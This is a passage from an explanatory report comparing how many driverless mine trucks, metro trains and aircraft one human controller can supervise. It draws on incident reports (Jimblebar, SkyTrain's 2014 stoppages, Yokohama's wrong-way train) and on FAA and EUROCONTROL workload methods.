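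| Drill rigs at one type of workstation | 3 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |

The bulldozers need more help than the trucks do. An operator drives each one remotely for its first push in a new strip of ground, and has to reconnect after 12 passes if the job isn't finished. Operators at one mine started with two bulldozers and worked up to four.

Even if Komatsu's claim is too optimistic, driverless trucks save a lot of labour. The company says that a truck running around the clock normally needs five drivers, allowing for shifts and travel to remote sites, so 25 trucks would need 125. On the same basis, keeping one controller and one builder on duty at all times would take about ten people. None of these ratios include technicians and other new field staff, who would add to that total.

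### Roy Hill

Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, has a much larger fleet than Komatsu's average site. It planned to convert 96 trucks (Oates, 2023, *Roy Hill rolls out driverless trucks to create world’s largest autonomous mine*), but the final number was 78 Caterpillar and Hitachi trucks. Epiroc, which supplies the automation, had converted all of them by October 2025 and said 60 were allocated to autonomous operation (Epiroc, 2025). The control centre is in Perth, about 1,100 km away.

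Roy Hill does not appear to have published how many controllers it employs. If each controller supervised 25 trucks, the mine would need three or four on duty at a time. The job advertisement describes 12-hour shifts with seven days on and seven off, so each desk would need four controllers and the mine would employ 12 to 16 in total.

Under the 2023 plan, more than 200 other vehicles would be equipped to work around the driverless trucks. With three controllers on duty, that would make over 90 vehicles per controller, including the trucks. Drivers of the other vehicles watch for hazards themselves, but controllers have to manage their access to the autonomous zone. If each of these vehicles entered once a shift and the radio check took a minute, the checks would occupy each controller for 67 minutes, or about 9% of the shift.

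Trips would be far too frequent for controllers to plan one by one. Epiroc reported in October 2025 that the trucks had moved more than 250 million tonnes, and its *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) puts the total by January at more than 300 million, moved in about 1.2 million trips. That is roughly 250 tonnes per trip and, between October and January, 2,300 trips a day. A controller with a third of the fleet would have a truck starting a new trip about every two minutes.

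### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

The strongest-sounding safety figure is a 91% fall in the rate of truck incidents at the mine in Pascoe's study, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify as BHP's Jimblebar. The fall occurred between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while the mine was changing from manual to driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues analysed 998 incidents, 566 involving manual trucks and 432 involving driverless ones.

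The yearly figures make the 91% less impressive:

| Financial year | Truck incidents per million hours driven |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589 |
| 2015 | 858 |
| 2016 | 724 |
| 2017 | 540 |
| 2018 | 51 |

The rate rose at first, and after three years it was only 8% below where it had started. Almost all of the fall came in the final year. Over the full period, driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, about 11% fewer than the 968 for manual trucks.

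The paper also gives an overall average of 921 incidents per million hours. This is higher than the rate in any single year, which is impossible if the average and the yearly rates use the same incidents and hours. The 91% is therefore poor evidence of how much safer the driverless trucks were.

The study is also limited to one mine, with no comparison mine that kept its drivers. Staff had filed many of the driverless incidents under financial impact instead of safety, and the researchers found them only after widening their search. Some of the fall could reflect changes in what people reported.

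The types of incident are more informative. Drivers of manual trucks suffered 136 injuries, while the driverless operation recorded three, all to technicians. There were 74 failures to give way between manual trucks and none between driverless trucks. But driverless trucks left their lanes 190 times, mainly because of road conditions and lost connections. They stopped at once when they lost the network, which kept them from driving on without a connection but created a smaller danger, because the sudden braking often took them out of their lane.

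Rio Tinto has also reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its manual ones. The company made this comparison itself, and the sites may differ in other ways. Still, removing hundreds of drivers from a pit should reduce injuries. Neither set of figures shows the best number of trucks per controller.

### Collisions in the pit

In August 2014 a driverless truck at an unnamed mine hit a water cart, a vehicle that sprays roads to keep dust down, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn at a junction that was in the software but not marked on the ground. The cart's driver, coming the other way, didn't realise the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

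The regulator attributed the crash to poor procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. Giving each controller fewer trucks might not have prevented it, because the controller's map did not show that the real junction was unmarked.

On February 11, 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). According to a press account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite, the truck stopped when it lost Wi-Fi. When the connection returned, the truck detected the parked vehicle behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it.

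Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that there was some failure involving communication between the truck and the control room. The accounts don't explain why the truck moved. Fortescue's statement could be true of the truck's own software but leave out the network, which a controller 1,000 km away depends on completely. Komatsu's claim of zero "system related" injuries likewise depends on what the company counts as part of the system.

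A month later, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub* gives their speeds as 27 km/h and 14 km/h. The state's director of mine safety said an empty truck had lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*.

These crashes are fairly typical of a larger set. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 official summaries of driverless truck incidents from 2010 to 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path that the system had reserved for a truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten others, trucks lost traction on wet roads. The summaries can't be used to calculate a crash rate because they leave out incidents that mines didn't have to report. But they suggest that the people still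 driving in the pit cause more trouble than the trucks' navigation.

Recovering a stopped truck can be dangerous too. In December 2019 a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped, as they should. Two workers went to move them manually, but the trucks drove forward as the workers tried to board, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021).

The trucks had stopped, but nobody had suspended them. Staff had deactivated the nearby light vehicles in the tracking system, which removed the virtual bubbles around those vehicles, so the trucks had a clear road and resumed work. The system worked as designed, but the workers didn't understand which mode the trucks were in, and the trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard. A stopped truck can wait safely for a controller, but running many trucks per controller also depends on people in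 the pit who may have to approach a stopped truck.

### How hard do controllers work?

Incidents take up little of a controller's time. At the recorded rate of 866 incidents per million hours, 25 trucks running continuously would have one about every two days. But the controller with 25 trucks told a researcher that the job was "relentless", because planning the trucks' work never stopped.

People contact controllers by radio, by telephone and in person. Field staff can't tell whether a controller is busy, and routine requests to enter the zone interrupt map building, which requires long periods of concentration. Several controllers who had worked with manual fleets said automation had increased their workload. When the trucks had drivers, dozens of people could solve small problems themselves.

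Chirgwin's research, cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, found that controllers at several sites sometimes went six hours, or even a whole shift, without a break. Often nobody was free to replace them. When a controller did take a break, a colleague or supervisor might take over the trucks. If each controller had 25 trucks, the colleague would then have 50.

A shortage of trained controllers makes this worse, because overworked people leave and the rest have more to do. Controllers also had to do some avoidable work, such as writing reports on events that the software had already recorded. A mine could reduce their workload by dropping such tasks, without changing the number of trucks.

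This evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation. It doesn't include error rates at different ratios or the share of time controllers spend on requests. So 25 trucks per controller is common practice, but these studies don't establish that it is a safe limit.

Drivers in the pit also have problems with attention. In *Human systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction*, Burgess-Limerick lists frequent nuisance alarms in vehicles with collision warning systems, which had no order of priority and competed with radio conversations. In one near miss from the official summaries, a driver was looking at the tracking screen between the front seats, and the car and a driverless truck stopped about four metres apart. In another, a car drove less than ten metres in front of a truck that had braked for it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to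 stop.

Heavy rain or a network failure can affect many trucks at once, and controllers may be dealing with a breakdown at the same time. They can keep the trucks safe without answering each one separately, by imposing a lower speed on a whole area or suspending the fleet. Waymo can similarly mark a district as having a blackout, but it can't clear everybody else off the road.

### What Western Australia requires

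Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), doesn't set a number of trucks per controller. It also doesn't apply to remote operations centres, including those in Perth where Rio Tinto's and Roy Hill's controllers work, although the controllers' employers still have general duties under safety law.

Where the code does apply, mines should have competent staff and document an assessment of each person's skills. They should also consider how people respond to alarms, and plan for the loss of experienced staff. The code lists the danger of someone restarting a truck remotely without knowing enough about its surroundings. It has no test for whether a controller has too much to do.

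Most of its advice concerns the mine itself. Companies should separate driverless trucks from other traffic where possible, control every entrance to the autonomous area and consider separate roads for light vehicles. The mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one, even if the trucks lose contact with the control system. Emergency procedures should let staff isolate the area and shut the machines down.

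The code is guidance. A company can use another method that is at least as safe, but courts may treat the code as evidence of what was practicable. ABLIS's government listing, *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, still recommends the code for meeting current safety law. On rain, the code only gives stopping work in bad weather as an example of a safety measure, without setting a threshold.

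Komatsu similarly wants its customers to have barriers and signs around the driverless area, wide and well-maintained roads, simple fixed routes and as few vehicles with drivers as possible. Each condition reduces the number of situations a truck or controller has to deal with. A mine that let untracked vehicles in would have to rely on the trucks' sensors alone to avoid them, and could not assume that 25 trucks per controller was still reasonable.

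Written rules can be a weak way to keep machines apart. At a mine in New South Wales in 2019, an excavator collided with a semi-autonomous bulldozer, even though a procedure was supposed to keep machines with drivers out of strips where those bulldozers were working. The person in charge of the bulldozers was a trainee under instruction and was supervising only three.

The Western Australian code also lists the faults a mine has to report. These include a truck failing to stop when the control room commands it, but not a truck failing to start, because a stationary truck is usually only a production problem.

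## How are control rooms for driverless trains staffed?

Three controllers direct up to 69 trains at once on SkyTrain, a driverless metro in Vancouver. That is up to 23 trains each, close to the 25 trucks per controller in a typical mine. Signalling keeps the trains apart, so the controllers mostly deal with delays and passengers. Including the attendants who go to stopped trains and check alarms, SkyTrain has little more than one train per person on duty.

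### Grades of automation

The international standard IEC 62290 divides train operation into four main grades of automation:

- Grade 1: a driver controls the train and follows the signals.
- Grade 2: the train runs automatically between stations, but a driver in the cab supervises it and can take over.
- Grade 3: the train has no driver in the cab, but a member of staff rides on board.
- Grade 4: the train can normally run with no staff on board.

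According to Cox, a railway engineer who worked on Copenhagen's driverless metro, automating the motors and brakes is fairly easy, and engineers managed it before microprocessors were common. Keeping a service going after a breakdown is much harder with no driver on board to find the fault. At grade 4, someone has to find it from the control room or travel to the train.

### How signalling keeps trains apart

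Most new driverless metros use communications-based train control, which repeats four steps continuously:

1. Each train sends its position to a central computer by radio.
2. The computer calculates how far each train can go, given the trains ahead and the state of the track.
3. It sends each train this limit, called a movement authority.
4. The computer on board controls the speed so that the train can stop before the limit.

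If one train breaks down, the limit for the train behind it stops moving forward, and that train stops too. In SkyTrain's system, which dates from the 1980s, each central computer controls one part of the network, and the trains there also stop if they lose contact with it.

Controllers can close a section of track or brake a train, but they don't have to notice when two trains are getting too close. This is a large part of why one person can direct 23 trains. Aircraft in flight have no equivalent to railway track and signalling.

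Controllers do little work to start the service. *Benefits of Automation* (2022), from Ireland's National Transport Authority, describes a typical morning on a fully automated line. The trains switch on remotely and test themselves, and the control system then assigns each one to a departure.

### What the control room does

In the control room of Vancouver's SkyTrain, three mainline operators each direct the trains on one part of the network, according to *Step inside the SkyTrain Control Centre* (2023), a podcast by the city's transport authority, TransLink. The room also has a desk for the electricity supply and one for communications, where an operator makes announcements, responds to alarms and answers emergency calls from stations.

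During the visit, sensors at the end of a platform detected movement towards the track. The communications operator called out the location, and a mainline operator applied the emergency brakes on an approaching train. A camera showed that birds had set off the alarm, but the control room still sent an attendant to check. Some other railways rely on the camera in such cases, but SkyTrain accepts a longer delay to avoid missing a person on the track.

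A medical emergency takes more work. If a passenger is having a seizure and can't get off, the train has to stay where it is. The communications operator calls an ambulance and tells passengers on other trains why they are waiting. The control room then has to plan a different train service, often with trains in both directions sharing one track, and may need to arrange buses. The first reliable information about the passenger usually comes from an attendant who has reached the train.

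Automation can also reduce controllers' work in an emergency. If a smoke alarm goes off on one of Copenhagen's trains, the system automatically holds the trains already in the station and sends others through without stopping. A controller chooses how to ventilate the station, and that one choice starts the fans, stops the downward escalators, lights the exit signs and alerts the fire brigade.

SkyTrain's controllers are busier between about 12:30 and 4:30 a.m., when there are no passengers, than during the day. More than 100 people may be working on the tracks overnight. TransLink's *Pulling the curtain back on who keeps SkyTrain operating* (2020) explains that these workers need a permit from the control room, which first has to cut the power and close the area to automatic trains. The same number of controllers work day and night. The number of passenger trains per controller is a poor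 guide to workload because it falls to zero overnight, when controllers are busier.

### How many trains per person?

Public figures allow a comparison of three driverless metros, although they don't all count the same thing. *Copenhagen Metro* (Cox, 2014) reports that Copenhagen's original line had a fleet of 34 trains and at least five people in the control room at peak times. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) says the Yokohama Seaside Line had three dispatchers, two for trains and stations and one for power and other equipment.

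In 2014, Vancouver's SkyTrain ran up to 58 trains and had 40 to 45 attendants and field supervisors on duty, according to *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (McNeil Management Services, 2014). This independent review, which TransLink commissioned, has the best count of SkyTrain's field staff.

| Metro | Trains | Per person directing trains | Per person in the control room | Per person including field staff |
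|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, 2023 | 69 in service at peak | 23 | 14 | Unknown |
| Vancouver, 2014 | Up to 58 in service | Unknown | Unknown | About 1.2 |
| Copenhagen, 2014 | Fleet of 34 | Unknown | At most 7 | Under 3 |
| Yokohama, 2019 | Fleet of about 18 | At most 9 | At most 6 | Unknown |

The last figure for Vancouver assumes four or five people in the control room. In Copenhagen, each steward patrolled about three of the 22 stations, so covering them all takes seven or eight stewards. But the metro employed about 90 stewards, enough for around 22 on duty at a time if each position needs four employees. That would mean only about 1.3 trains per person.

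Copenhagen's newer Cityring line was due to have about 14 stewards for 28 trains at peak times, or two trains per steward. Cox expected an average of 1.4 trains per steward over the whole day (0.72 stewards per train). There are fewer trains per steward outside the peak because the number of trains falls faster than the number of stewards.

Metros need many field staff because attendants have to travel. An attendant at one end of the line can't quickly help a train at the other, so the railway needs someone close to every station. The workload alone wouldn't require so many people. In 2014 SkyTrain had about 450 track intrusion alarms a month, or 15 a day. Even if each took an attendant 15 minutes, the total would be less than four hours of work a day for the whole group. An operator in a robotaxi centre can answer a car anywhere in the city without travelling.

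Where staff are also affects how quickly they can respond. Copenhagen's stewards aimed to reach an incident in under ten minutes, and the metro avoided having them gather in one place at shift changes. SkyTrain averaged more than one attendant or supervisor per station, but staff sometimes took over 15 minutes to check an alarm. Attendants there also help passengers, give first aid, repair trains and drive them manually, so the nearest one may be busy.

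A railway can need fewer field staff as it becomes more reliable. When Copenhagen's metro opened, stewards rode on the trains to deal with faults quickly, and additional guides helped passengers. The metro later needed fewer guides and moved to patrols. A new line may therefore need more staff per train than a mature line using the same technology.

Removing drivers can save money even if the railway still needs field staff. A study for the Danish Ministry of Transport found a strong business case for driverless trains with roaming staff on Copenhagen's suburban railway. The case was weaker if each train carried an attendant.

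### Vancouver's stoppages in July 2014

On July 17, 2014, a circuit board failed in one of SkyTrain's control computers. At 4:38 p.m. the trains in that part of the network stopped, as designed. The spare boards had different connectors, so staff eventually used one from a training simulator. The computer was working again at 7:50 p.m., but normal service didn't resume until 10:33 p.m.

About 30 minutes after the trains stopped, some passengers opened the doors and walked out along the line. The control room had no cameras there, so its staff had to cut the power in case people were on the track. This also turned off the ventilation on the other trains in the section. It was a warm day, and some of the passengers who stayed on board waited nearly two hours.

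Staff therefore had about half an hour to respond, and missing that deadline on one train made conditions worse on others. An attendant reached the first train after 24 minutes. But SkyTrain's rules allowed staff to drive only one train manually at a time, so a train could still be stuck with an attendant on board.

Four days later, an electrician working on a power panel caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. At 12:12 p.m. the control room lost its telephones, radio, cameras and most of its screens. The trains were still running normally, but the staff thought they had stopped. At 12:25 the staff reset the main power switch, which shut down the control computers and stopped every train on the network. If they had known the trains were running, they could have used software to bring them all to stations first.

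Extra controllers would have seen the same blank screens, so they would have been no better informed. They also could not have restored service much faster, because staff had to drive the trains one at a time to a set point and re-enter each into the system. The computers were running by 1:13 p.m. and normal service returned at 5:17, so re-entering nearly 60 trains took about four minutes each. Twice as many trains would take twice as long this way. The Canada Line, a separate driverless metro in Vancouver, already had a feature that made re-entry much simpler.

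### Did SkyTrain have enough staff?

A review by McNeil Management Services concluded that SkyTrain's field staff could not attend to every train and station quickly enough in a major stoppage. It recommended that staff be able to reach a station in about ten minutes and a stopped train in about 20, before passengers were likely to leave the train.

SkyTrain had too few staff to cover every station and every train stopped between stations in a long delay. Nearly half of the trains in such a delay are at platforms, where passengers can get off by themselves. With 58 trains, about 30 would be between stations. Covering those trains and the 33 stations would take about 63 people, and SkyTrain had at most about 45. That was enough for one person per stranded train, but many attendants helped passengers at the stations instead.

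The review estimated that meeting the response targets would cost about C$1 million a year. Putting an employee on every train, as London's Docklands Light Railway does, would have cost almost C$20 million a year, or about C$345,000 for each of the 58 trains. At that rate, C$1 million would have paid for only about three more people on duty at a time, too few to make up the shortage in a stoppage across the whole network.

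Changing the rule on manual driving looks like better value than adding an automatic restart feature. Attendants could then have moved several trains at once, at almost no cost. The restart feature would have cost about C$5 million and shortened the recovery, but it would not have helped passengers while the computer was down.

Communication was another major problem. Many of the loudspeakers were hard to understand, the call centre dropped calls, and passengers on older trains may not have known that they could open the windows. SkyTrain afterwards began making announcements every two or three minutes during delays. If these persuade passengers to stay on board, attendants have more time to reach the train.

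TransLink (2014) accepted all 20 recommendations, at an estimated cost of C$71 million. About C$30 million of that was for better loudspeakers, plus signs and speakers at station entrances. Nobody was injured in either stoppage, so the fallback state worked as a safety measure. But each train carried up to 500 people, who would not wait on board indefinitely.

### The wrong-way train in Yokohama

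On June 1, 2019, a driverless train on the Yokohama Seaside Line left Shin-Sugita station in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a cable that had rubbed against a metal edge until it broke. That cable carried the command for outbound travel to the motor controls, and another carried the command for inbound travel. If neither carried a command, the motor controls kept the last direction in their memory.

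The outbound cable failed during an outbound trip, but the train continued normally because "outbound" was still in its memory. The inbound cable still worked, so the train returned to Shin-Sugita as usual. When it was due to leave again, the outbound command didn't reach the motors, and they used the stored inbound direction. The signalling showed the correct direction because it got that information through a different cable. A function for detecting backward movement didn't work without a direction command.

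The train hit the buffer at 25 km/h, about eight seconds after it started moving. The dispatchers had received no earlier alarm and learned of the problem from their screens, which showed that the emergency brake had come on, and from a passenger's call. Even a dispatcher responsible for only that train would have had to notice the movement on a camera, understand it and stop the train within a few seconds.

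However, an earlier warning was technically possible, because the train's event recorder shows that the cable lost power on the previous outbound trip, at least half an hour before the crash. If that power loss had triggered an alarm, one dispatcher could have taken the train out of service. The board noted that a crew on a staffed train can detect abnormal movement, whereas a driverless system has to detect it automatically. The accident is therefore evidence about fault detection, and it doesn't show that two dispatchers were too few for the line.

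The railway went back to one driver per train when it reopened. It ran about 60% of the usual number of trains, Japan Today reported. Having one operator supervise many trains depends on trusting the automation, and a company that loses that trust may suddenly need many more trained drivers.

### Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains

AutoHaul is the driverless system on Rio Tinto's iron ore railway in Western Australia. Jackson reported in Railway Gazette International in 2019 that 51 of the company's 57 trains could run without a driver. The network had 1,700 km of track, and a round trip of about 1,000 km typically took 36 hours. The state's environmental regulator, DWER (2026), gives the network's length as about 1,980 km.

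Rio Tinto controls the trains from Perth, about 1,500 km away, in the same centre as its driverless haul trucks. Staff there set the routes, and computers then run the trains, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. If sensors detect an obstacle on a level crossing, the signalling system shortens the distance the approaching train is authorised to travel, so that it stops before the crossing.

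Controllers can also watch the railway's 42 public crossings on cameras, which switch on as a train approaches. If each train passes half of the crossings twice per round trip, the 51 trains would together pass a crossing about 60 times an hour. Watching each pass for 30 seconds would take half of one controller's time. If a train hits something, a controller reviews the video before deciding whether the train can continue.

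Rio Tinto does not appear to have published how many controllers direct the trains. If each handled 23 trains, as in Vancouver, two or three would be enough for 51 trains, but controllers in the two systems do different tasks. The railway still needs drivers at the ports, in coastal yards and at some mines, so its trains are driverless for only part of each trip.

Some former drivers now work in rapid response teams around the network. They make small repairs, restart the automatic system or drive a train manually. The distance from these teams to the trains isn't public either. If ten teams shared the original 1,700 km of track equally, a stopped train could be up to 85 km from the nearest team, more than an hour by road. Passengers on a stopped SkyTrain would have started walking by then. An ore train has no passengers and can wait for a team, although it may block the line for other trains.

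### How AutoHaul won approval

Rio Tinto tested its automatic trains with drivers on board before removing the drivers. The new signalling was ready in 2016, and drivers supervised the automatic trains during 2017. Representatives of Australia's rail safety regulator attended the first fully driverless trial, according to Mining Technology. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reported that by the time the regulator approved driverless operation in 2018, automatic trains with drivers on board were covering more than 65% of the distance travelled on the network.

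The first driverless delivery followed on July 10, 2018, when a train carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 km, according to Rio Tinto. By February 2019, 90% of the company's trains ran without drivers. Running automated trains with drivers aboard first could show how often and why the drivers had to intervene, which is needed to estimate how many controllers would be workable. But the published accounts of the approval don't mention a limit on trains per controller.

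On May 13, 2024, a driverless train ran into the back of a stationary one, derailing 22 wagons. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reported that the line had fully reopened within about a week. Australia's transport safety bureau decided not to investigate, but the rail regulator's inquiry continued, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

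The Mining and Energy Union blamed the collision on an "on-site" override that it said someone had sent to the driverless train. It said the override was meant for helping a broken-down train when a person was driving the locomotive, and that Rio Tinto had since suspended it. The union faulted the company's safety procedures rather than a single controller's error. This is the union's account, not an official finding.

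If the account is right, the collision happened because staff had bypassed the protection that normally keeps trains apart. A rescue train has to approach a stopped one, so the signalling can't simply keep them separated. The controller then has to manage a task the automation usually handles, while still responsible for the other trains.

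## How is the number of aircraft per air traffic controller limited?

Keeping aircraft apart is largely the controllers' job, whereas signalling does it automatically for trains. The number of aircraft each controller can handle therefore depends on how much of the controller's time each aircraft takes. Authorities in the United States and Europe estimate that time, compare it with forecast traffic and try to act before a controller has too much to do. Neither uses one fixed number of aircraft per controller.

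### What a controller does in a sector

A sector is a block of airspace with boundaries on the map and an upper and lower limit. One controller, or a small team, is responsible for all the aircraft in it and talks to their pilots by radio. Flynn, in a presentation for the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, divides the work into four tasks:

- accepting aircraft as they enter the sector
- searching for conflicts, meaning aircraft that are due to pass too close to each other
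- resolving those conflicts, for example by telling a pilot to change height or direction
- handing aircraft over to the next controller as they leave

Controllers' time limits the number of aircraft in a sector, because the sector typically has room for more aircraft than its controllers can manage, according to Hanson, Gulding and Afshar in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*. Controllers search for conflicts continuously, which takes time even when there are none to find.

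### The American formula

The Monitor Alert Parameter is the number of aircraft at which the FAA's computers warn traffic managers that a sector may become too busy to work efficiently. Reaching that number triggers a review, but a sector can exceed it.

From 1995 to 2018, the FAA calculated this number from the average time that flights spent in the sector. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) contains the rules from that period, which amount to four steps:

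1. Measure the average time a flight spends in the sector between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. over five weekdays.
2. Divide that time by 36 seconds, the time a controller was assumed to need for each flight.
3. If the result is more than 18, reduce it to 18.
4. Raise or lower it by up to three aircraft to suit the sector. Larger changes need the agreement of the traffic managers and of representatives of the controllers' area.

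The threshold was therefore five aircraft for a sector that flights crossed in three minutes, and 18 for one that took 12 minutes or more. The 36 seconds came from human factors experts at the US Department of Transportation, according to *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity* (Hof, 2014).

In Hof's example, 20 flights pass through a sector in 15 minutes and spend a total of 120 minutes there, an average of six minutes (360 seconds) each. Dividing 360 by the 36 seconds of controller time each flight takes gives a threshold of ten aircraft. The 20 flights take 12 of the controller's 15 minutes, so utilisation is 80%. If all 120 minutes fall within the 15-minute period, the sector contains eight aircraft on average. The same controller could therefore be described as handling 20 aircraft in 15 minutes or an average of eight at a time.

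This is the fan-out equation with different names, and it has the same weakness, since ten aircraft always present would keep the controller busy 100% of the time. The cap of 18 makes the threshold more cautious in large sectors, where 18 aircraft staying 20 minutes each would take up only 54% of the controller's time.

### What the formula got wrong

Hanson and colleagues compared the formula's results with the thresholds that the FAA's Miami centre actually used in 2015. Dividing the average time in each sector by the threshold gives the number of seconds a controller could spend on each flight when the sector is full:

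| Miami sector | Average time in sector | Formula before the cap | Threshold in use | Seconds available per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 6.3 minutes | 11 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 9.9 minutes | 17 | 14 | 43 |
| 19 | 16.0 minutes | 27 | 18 | 53 |
| 43 | 24.6 minutes | 41 | 19 | 78 |
| 3 | 15.5 minutes | 26 | 10 | 93 |

Controllers had almost four times as much time for each flight in sector 3 as in sector 46. Hanson and colleagues had no record of Miami's reasons for this difference, but they noticed that flights through sector 46 were very similar. In sector 3, some flights took less than three minutes and others more than 27, which probably made the traffic harder to manage. Local staff seem to have known that 36 seconds was wrong for their sectors and corrected it from experience.

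The average also varied between the seven autumn weeks studied, and the choice of week could change the calculated threshold for a single sector by as much as 4.6 aircraft. The researchers still advised the FAA to weigh the costs and benefits before developing a new method, because local adjustments appeared to have fixed the worst errors.

Two years later, the FAA replaced the formula with a method that estimates workload, developed with help from the research organisation MITRE. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that flight time didn't account for each sector's complexity or for changes over the years, and that the old formula covered only single sectors, although controllers often work several combined.

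The current order, FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, no longer has the table of flight times, the 36-second figure or the cap of 18 aircraft. A national workload model sets a baseline threshold for each sector, which local staff can change if they record their reasons. They can also adjust the threshold temporarily for storms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid. The order doesn't give the model's timings, so outsiders can no longer calculate a sector's threshold. An aircraft company that cites 18 aircraft per controller as the American limit would be relying on a superseded rule that was never a strict limit.

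### Why twice the traffic can be more than twice the work

The old formula also left out conflicts and counted only the work of coordinating flights between sectors, according to *Applications of a macroscopic model for en route sector capacity* (2008), a conference paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

A model that Cho (2011) describes, also from the laboratory, adds up several kinds of work. Handovers and routine scanning grow in proportion to the number of aircraft. Conflicts grow with its square, because each additional aircraft could come too close to any of the others:

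conflict rate = 2 × N² × horizontal miss distance × vertical miss distance × closing speed ÷ sector volume

Two aircraft are in conflict if they would pass within set miss distances of each other. Suppose ten aircraft keep a controller busy 60% of the time, with 20% spent on conflicts and 40% on other work. Putting 20 aircraft in the same sector would quadruple the conflict work to 80% and double the other work to 80%, for a total of 160% of the controller's time. If conflict work only doubled too, the total would be 120%.

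Robotaxis' requests for help usually grow roughly in proportion to the number of cars, except when cars block each other. A ratio that works for a few aircraft in a sector is therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens when a company flies many more there.

### Europe's 70% threshold

EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, estimates a sector's capacity by simulating its traffic. Its method, CAPAN, assigns a time to each task that an event in the sector creates for the controller, then adds up these times. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches its theoretical capacity when these tasks take 70% of the controller's working time, or 42 minutes in an hour.

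The other 30% includes work that the simulation can't tie to a particular event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen, so it isn't all spare time. This makes the threshold different from the 70% limit in research on people who control several drones, although the number is the same. A company that borrowed the European figure would have to check whether 18 minutes an hour is enough for its supervisors to monitor their aircraft.

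If each flight creates one minute of work, the threshold allows 42 flights an hour. If each flight also stays in the sector for 12 minutes, about eight are there at once. The controller on the radio often works with a second controller who plans ahead, and the ratio would then be about four aircraft per person.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the timings. An anonymous participant in an ICAO workshop (2025) wrote in a submitted question that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the FAA 90%, which is weak evidence of actual practice. If each flight takes one minute of work, thresholds of 60%, 70% and 90% would allow 36, 42 and 54 flights an hour.

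An hourly limit also allows flights to arrive close together. If all 42 flights arrive in the first 20 minutes, the controller has 42 minutes of work to do in those 20 minutes. The control centre at Maastricht therefore also limits how many flights can enter in any 20-minute period, according to Senger, a controller there.

In an hourly count, an aircraft that crosses a sector at a steady height counts the same as one that descends through other traffic. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* explains that planners allow for the difference by subtracting a buffer from the sector's limit. With the same controller and equipment, a sector that can handle 45 flights an hour in smooth, level traffic might have a limit of 38 to allow for waves of arrivals, or 30 if a seasonal airport nearby is likely to add many climbing and descending flights.

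### Acting before a sector is full

These thresholds work because traffic managers can predict most of the traffic. The FAA's system uses flight plans to predict where aircraft will be, or past traffic if an airline hasn't filed a plan yet. It predicts the number of aircraft in each sector for each minute and issues alerts for 15-minute periods, according to *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014). The display is green when traffic is below the threshold, yellow when it is close and red when it is above.

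Under the current order, managers must look at least one hour ahead, and the FAA recommends one and a half to two and a half hours. The 2014 version advised them to act about an hour before the busy period and to concentrate on overloads lasting more than five minutes. They have several options:

- accept the extra traffic if the peak is short
- split the sector between two controllers
- add a second controller to the same sector
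- space flights further apart, reroute them or hold them on the ground

Splitting a sector adds little capacity by the old formula if every flight has to cross both halves. Suppose flights take 12 minutes to cross a sector, and managers divide it into two halves that take six minutes each. Each half has a threshold of ten, so two controllers can handle 20 aircraft where one could handle 18, because every flight now needs 36 seconds from each controller. If managers split the sector by height instead, so that most flights stay in one half, each controller can handle 18. In practice, either split also reduces the number of conflicts each controller has to look for.

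Holding flights on the ground is the most useful option for the comparison with uncrewed aircraft, because it reduces the workload before the aircraft take off. It also costs money. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* puts delays related to air traffic management at 2.13 minutes per flight that year, the worst for decades, and their cost to airspace users at about €2.8 billion. Not all of that comes from a lack of controllers, but it gives an idea of how much the aviation industry will pay to avoid overload.

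The FAA's traffic managers must also keep a log of red alerts for 45 days, including how the sector was staffed and what action they took. If the same sector keeps having alerts at the same time of day, they have to analyse the cause and may redesign the sector. A similar log from a robotaxi company would show a regulator how often its agents fell behind, which a supervision ratio doesn't show.

Traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that they didn't always enter a lower threshold during bad weather, even when they were deliberately accepting less traffic. Flight plans also don't predict emergencies, so a forecast can show that 12 aircraft will be in a sector at 3 p.m., but not that one of them will have an engine failure.

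### One person for several airports

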